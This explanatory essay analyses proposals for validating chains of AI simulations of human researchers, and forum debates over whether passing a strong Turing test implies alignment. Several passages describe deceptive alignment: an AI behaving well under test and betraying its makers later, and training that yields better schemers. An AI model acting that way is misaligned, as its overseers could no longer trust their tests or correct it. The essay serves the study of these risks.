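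A copy can also fail at new work without having deceived anyone. In the discussion of Clymer's proposal, one commenter imagined putting a kind, well-behaved musician in charge of a country's economy, with bad results. The musician was sincere but lacked the skills for the job. Clymer answered that developers have to show separately that a system is as skilled as top human experts.

Another commenter added that the AI must try hard on long, confusing tasks that are difficult to check, and that testing for this isn't trivial. Clymer thought such testing might be expensive but not hard in principle. With a copy, the developer can at least compare its attempts with the original researcher's. But this shows only whether the copy works as she does, and she may also be wrong on such tasks.

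### The bank teller

The forum post *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* claims that a strong enough test would settle whether a copy is as trustworthy as its original. In an ordinary Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its answers. The post proposes a stronger version, which a copy passes only if it is statistically indistinguishable from its original to any detector built from people and machines with an enormous but limited amount of computing power.

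The post then imagines replacing everyone who runs the world with copies, one at a time, beginning with people such as the US president. This repeats the chain-rule argument with the whole world as the detector. If a replacement changed events, the rest of the world would have detected the copy, so the copy would have failed the test. If every copy passes, events go as they would have with the original people in charge.

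The commenter jimrandomh objected that a smarter-than-human AI would work out that it was in a test, behave as the testers wanted, and pursue its own goals afterwards. This worry is known as deceptive alignment. The post's author replied that such an AI would have failed the test, because passing requires it to act like the human "under all circumstances", including when nobody is looking.

A critic responded with an analogy in which a bank tests applicants for trustworthiness, and one passes, is hired as a teller, steals everything within reach and flees. The critic thought it would be odd to say that the thief had failed the test, because a bank tests people before their trustworthiness matters. The post's author answered that passing was a "purely mathematical criterion", like a building's centre of mass, and not a procedure anyone carries out. The critic said this reduced the post's claim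 to "aligned AI = aligned AI". The author disagreed, since a human might also betray you and a passing copy need only be as likely to do so as its original. The author thought the idea was useful because we know from history how large numbers of humans behave.

The two sides use different definitions of the strong form. As first written, it covers about a year of the person's life from "run-of-the-mill" starting conditions, such as being sleepy or slightly tipsy, so a copy that waits for an extraordinary opportunity could pass. The later definition covers all circumstances. A copy that met it would be as safe as the original, but no finite set of trials could show that a copy does. The comparison with a centre of mass hides this difficulty. An engineer can find a centre of mass from a few measurements because the laws of mechanics guarantee that the result holds in other conditions, but no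 known law connects a copy's behaviour in tests with its behaviour elsewhere.

In the second half of the analogy, the bank advertises the job at a community college and on a private forum for brilliant con artists. Suppose con artists always pass the test and honest applicants pass 95% of the time. If 1% of the applicants are con artists, they make up about 1% of those who pass. If half are, they make up 51%. In either case the bank learns almost nothing from a pass, so nearly all its confidence has to depend on knowing where the applicants came from.

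Interpreting a copy's test results requires knowing how the developer made it. The post proposes starting with a weakly superhuman AI and cutting down its abilities until it imitates a human, but this probably draws the copy from a group in which deceivers are more common. An imitator trained only to predict the researcher's record is more likely to be trustworthy, if Cohen and Hutter are right that such training is unlikely to produce a hidden planner.

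### From three months to 32 years

Clymer's chain of simulated researchers is meant to make each test resemble the work that follows it. A developer first trains a simulation that is as good as a particular person doing three months of work (Clymer's example was Yudkowsky, with whom he was arguing). That simulation helps to build and check one that is good for six months, which builds one good for twelve, and so on. Each new simulation has to handle work only somewhat longer than the work its predecessor has checked.

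Seven doublings turn three months into 384 months, or 32 years. Suppose each new simulation has a 95% chance of being as faithful as the one before, and that nobody ever repairs a loss. The chance that the last one is still faithful is

0.95⁷ ≈ 70%

For the whole chain to be 99% reliable, each link could fail only about once in 700 times. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 2,100 trials per link without a failure, and each full-length trial of the last link would contain 32 years of work.

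Clymer accepts that errors might compound if nobody watched for them, but says that faithful simulations would watch for them. They could create a varied population of simulations that make different mistakes and can notice and fix each other's. He compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small nudge and leaves the bowl only after a large one, though he doesn't know whether the comparison holds. He argues only that the simulations would maintain their safety about as well as humans would if they stayed in charge, not that the chain is safe.

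How much such repairs help depends on whether the simulations have the same faults. If they catch and repair nine in ten losses, the loss per link falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chain is about 97% reliable. But copies of one person tend to miss the same things. If none of them can detect 60% of the losses and they catch nine in ten of the rest, the loss per link is 3.2% and the chain is about 80% reliable. Clymer warns that a single idea could spread through a population of identical copies and change their values, and his argument requires that the agents go wrong no more uniformly than humans do.

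Yudkowsky likened the chain to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, until the smartest are running a government and sending back honest reports. Clymer accepted the description if "controlling" was changed to "creating". He agreed that the humans at the start couldn't restrain the simulations at the end, and said that each link requires trust. The developer's own tests therefore give direct evidence only about the early links. The evidence for a simulation good for 32 years would come from tests that other simulations designed, ran and reported.

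Another commenter thought the chain would fail even if every simulation were honest. Clymer had suggested that many three-month simulations working together could produce what a six-month one would. But some work has to happen in sequence, so ten people with three months each can't always do what one person does in six. If they work one after another, each can pass on only what fits in a message. If the developer divides the work into trivial pieces, the whole can be unsafe even if every piece is safe. The commenter added that Ought, a research organisation, had tried roughly this years before with no success.

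Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best and said he meant it only as an illustration. He had also bet that ten three-month simulations could tell whether a six-month simulation was as good as it should be. He may be right despite the objection, because checking can be easier than doing, but a judgment that takes one person six months to form may also take someone else months to assess.

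### What a warning sign is worth

Clymer and his critics agree that the chain is worthless if the first simulation is only pretending to be faithful. His example is a simulation that plans to do its six-month tasks safely, then betray its makers once it has the job of creating its successor. He hopes tests could detect such a thought. A commenter asked what the developer should do if they did. Training the simulation until the thought disappears would probably produce a better schemer, and the developer mostly couldn't tell whether the training had removed the scheming or only the evidence of it.

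Others proposed using the test only to accept or reject simulations. The developer would discard any simulation that showed the sign and train another by a different method. Suppose that half of the simulations a developer might train are faithful, that faithful ones always pass, and that pretenders pass 10% of the time. Then 91% of those that pass are faithful, no matter how many the developer has discarded, as long as each attempt starts fresh. If the developer instead trains the pretenders until they all pass, only 50% of those that pass are faithful, the same as without the test.

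Rejecting simulations helps less when good ones are rare or the test is poor. If 1% are faithful and these are only twice as likely to pass as the others, about 2% of those that pass are faithful. A commenter pointed out that repeated rejection resembles evolution, which can still produce simulations that pass without being faithful, though more slowly than direct training does. If a developer keeps choosing the methods that pass, new attempts are no longer independent of the test, and each round of choosing makes a pass weaker evidence of faithfulness.
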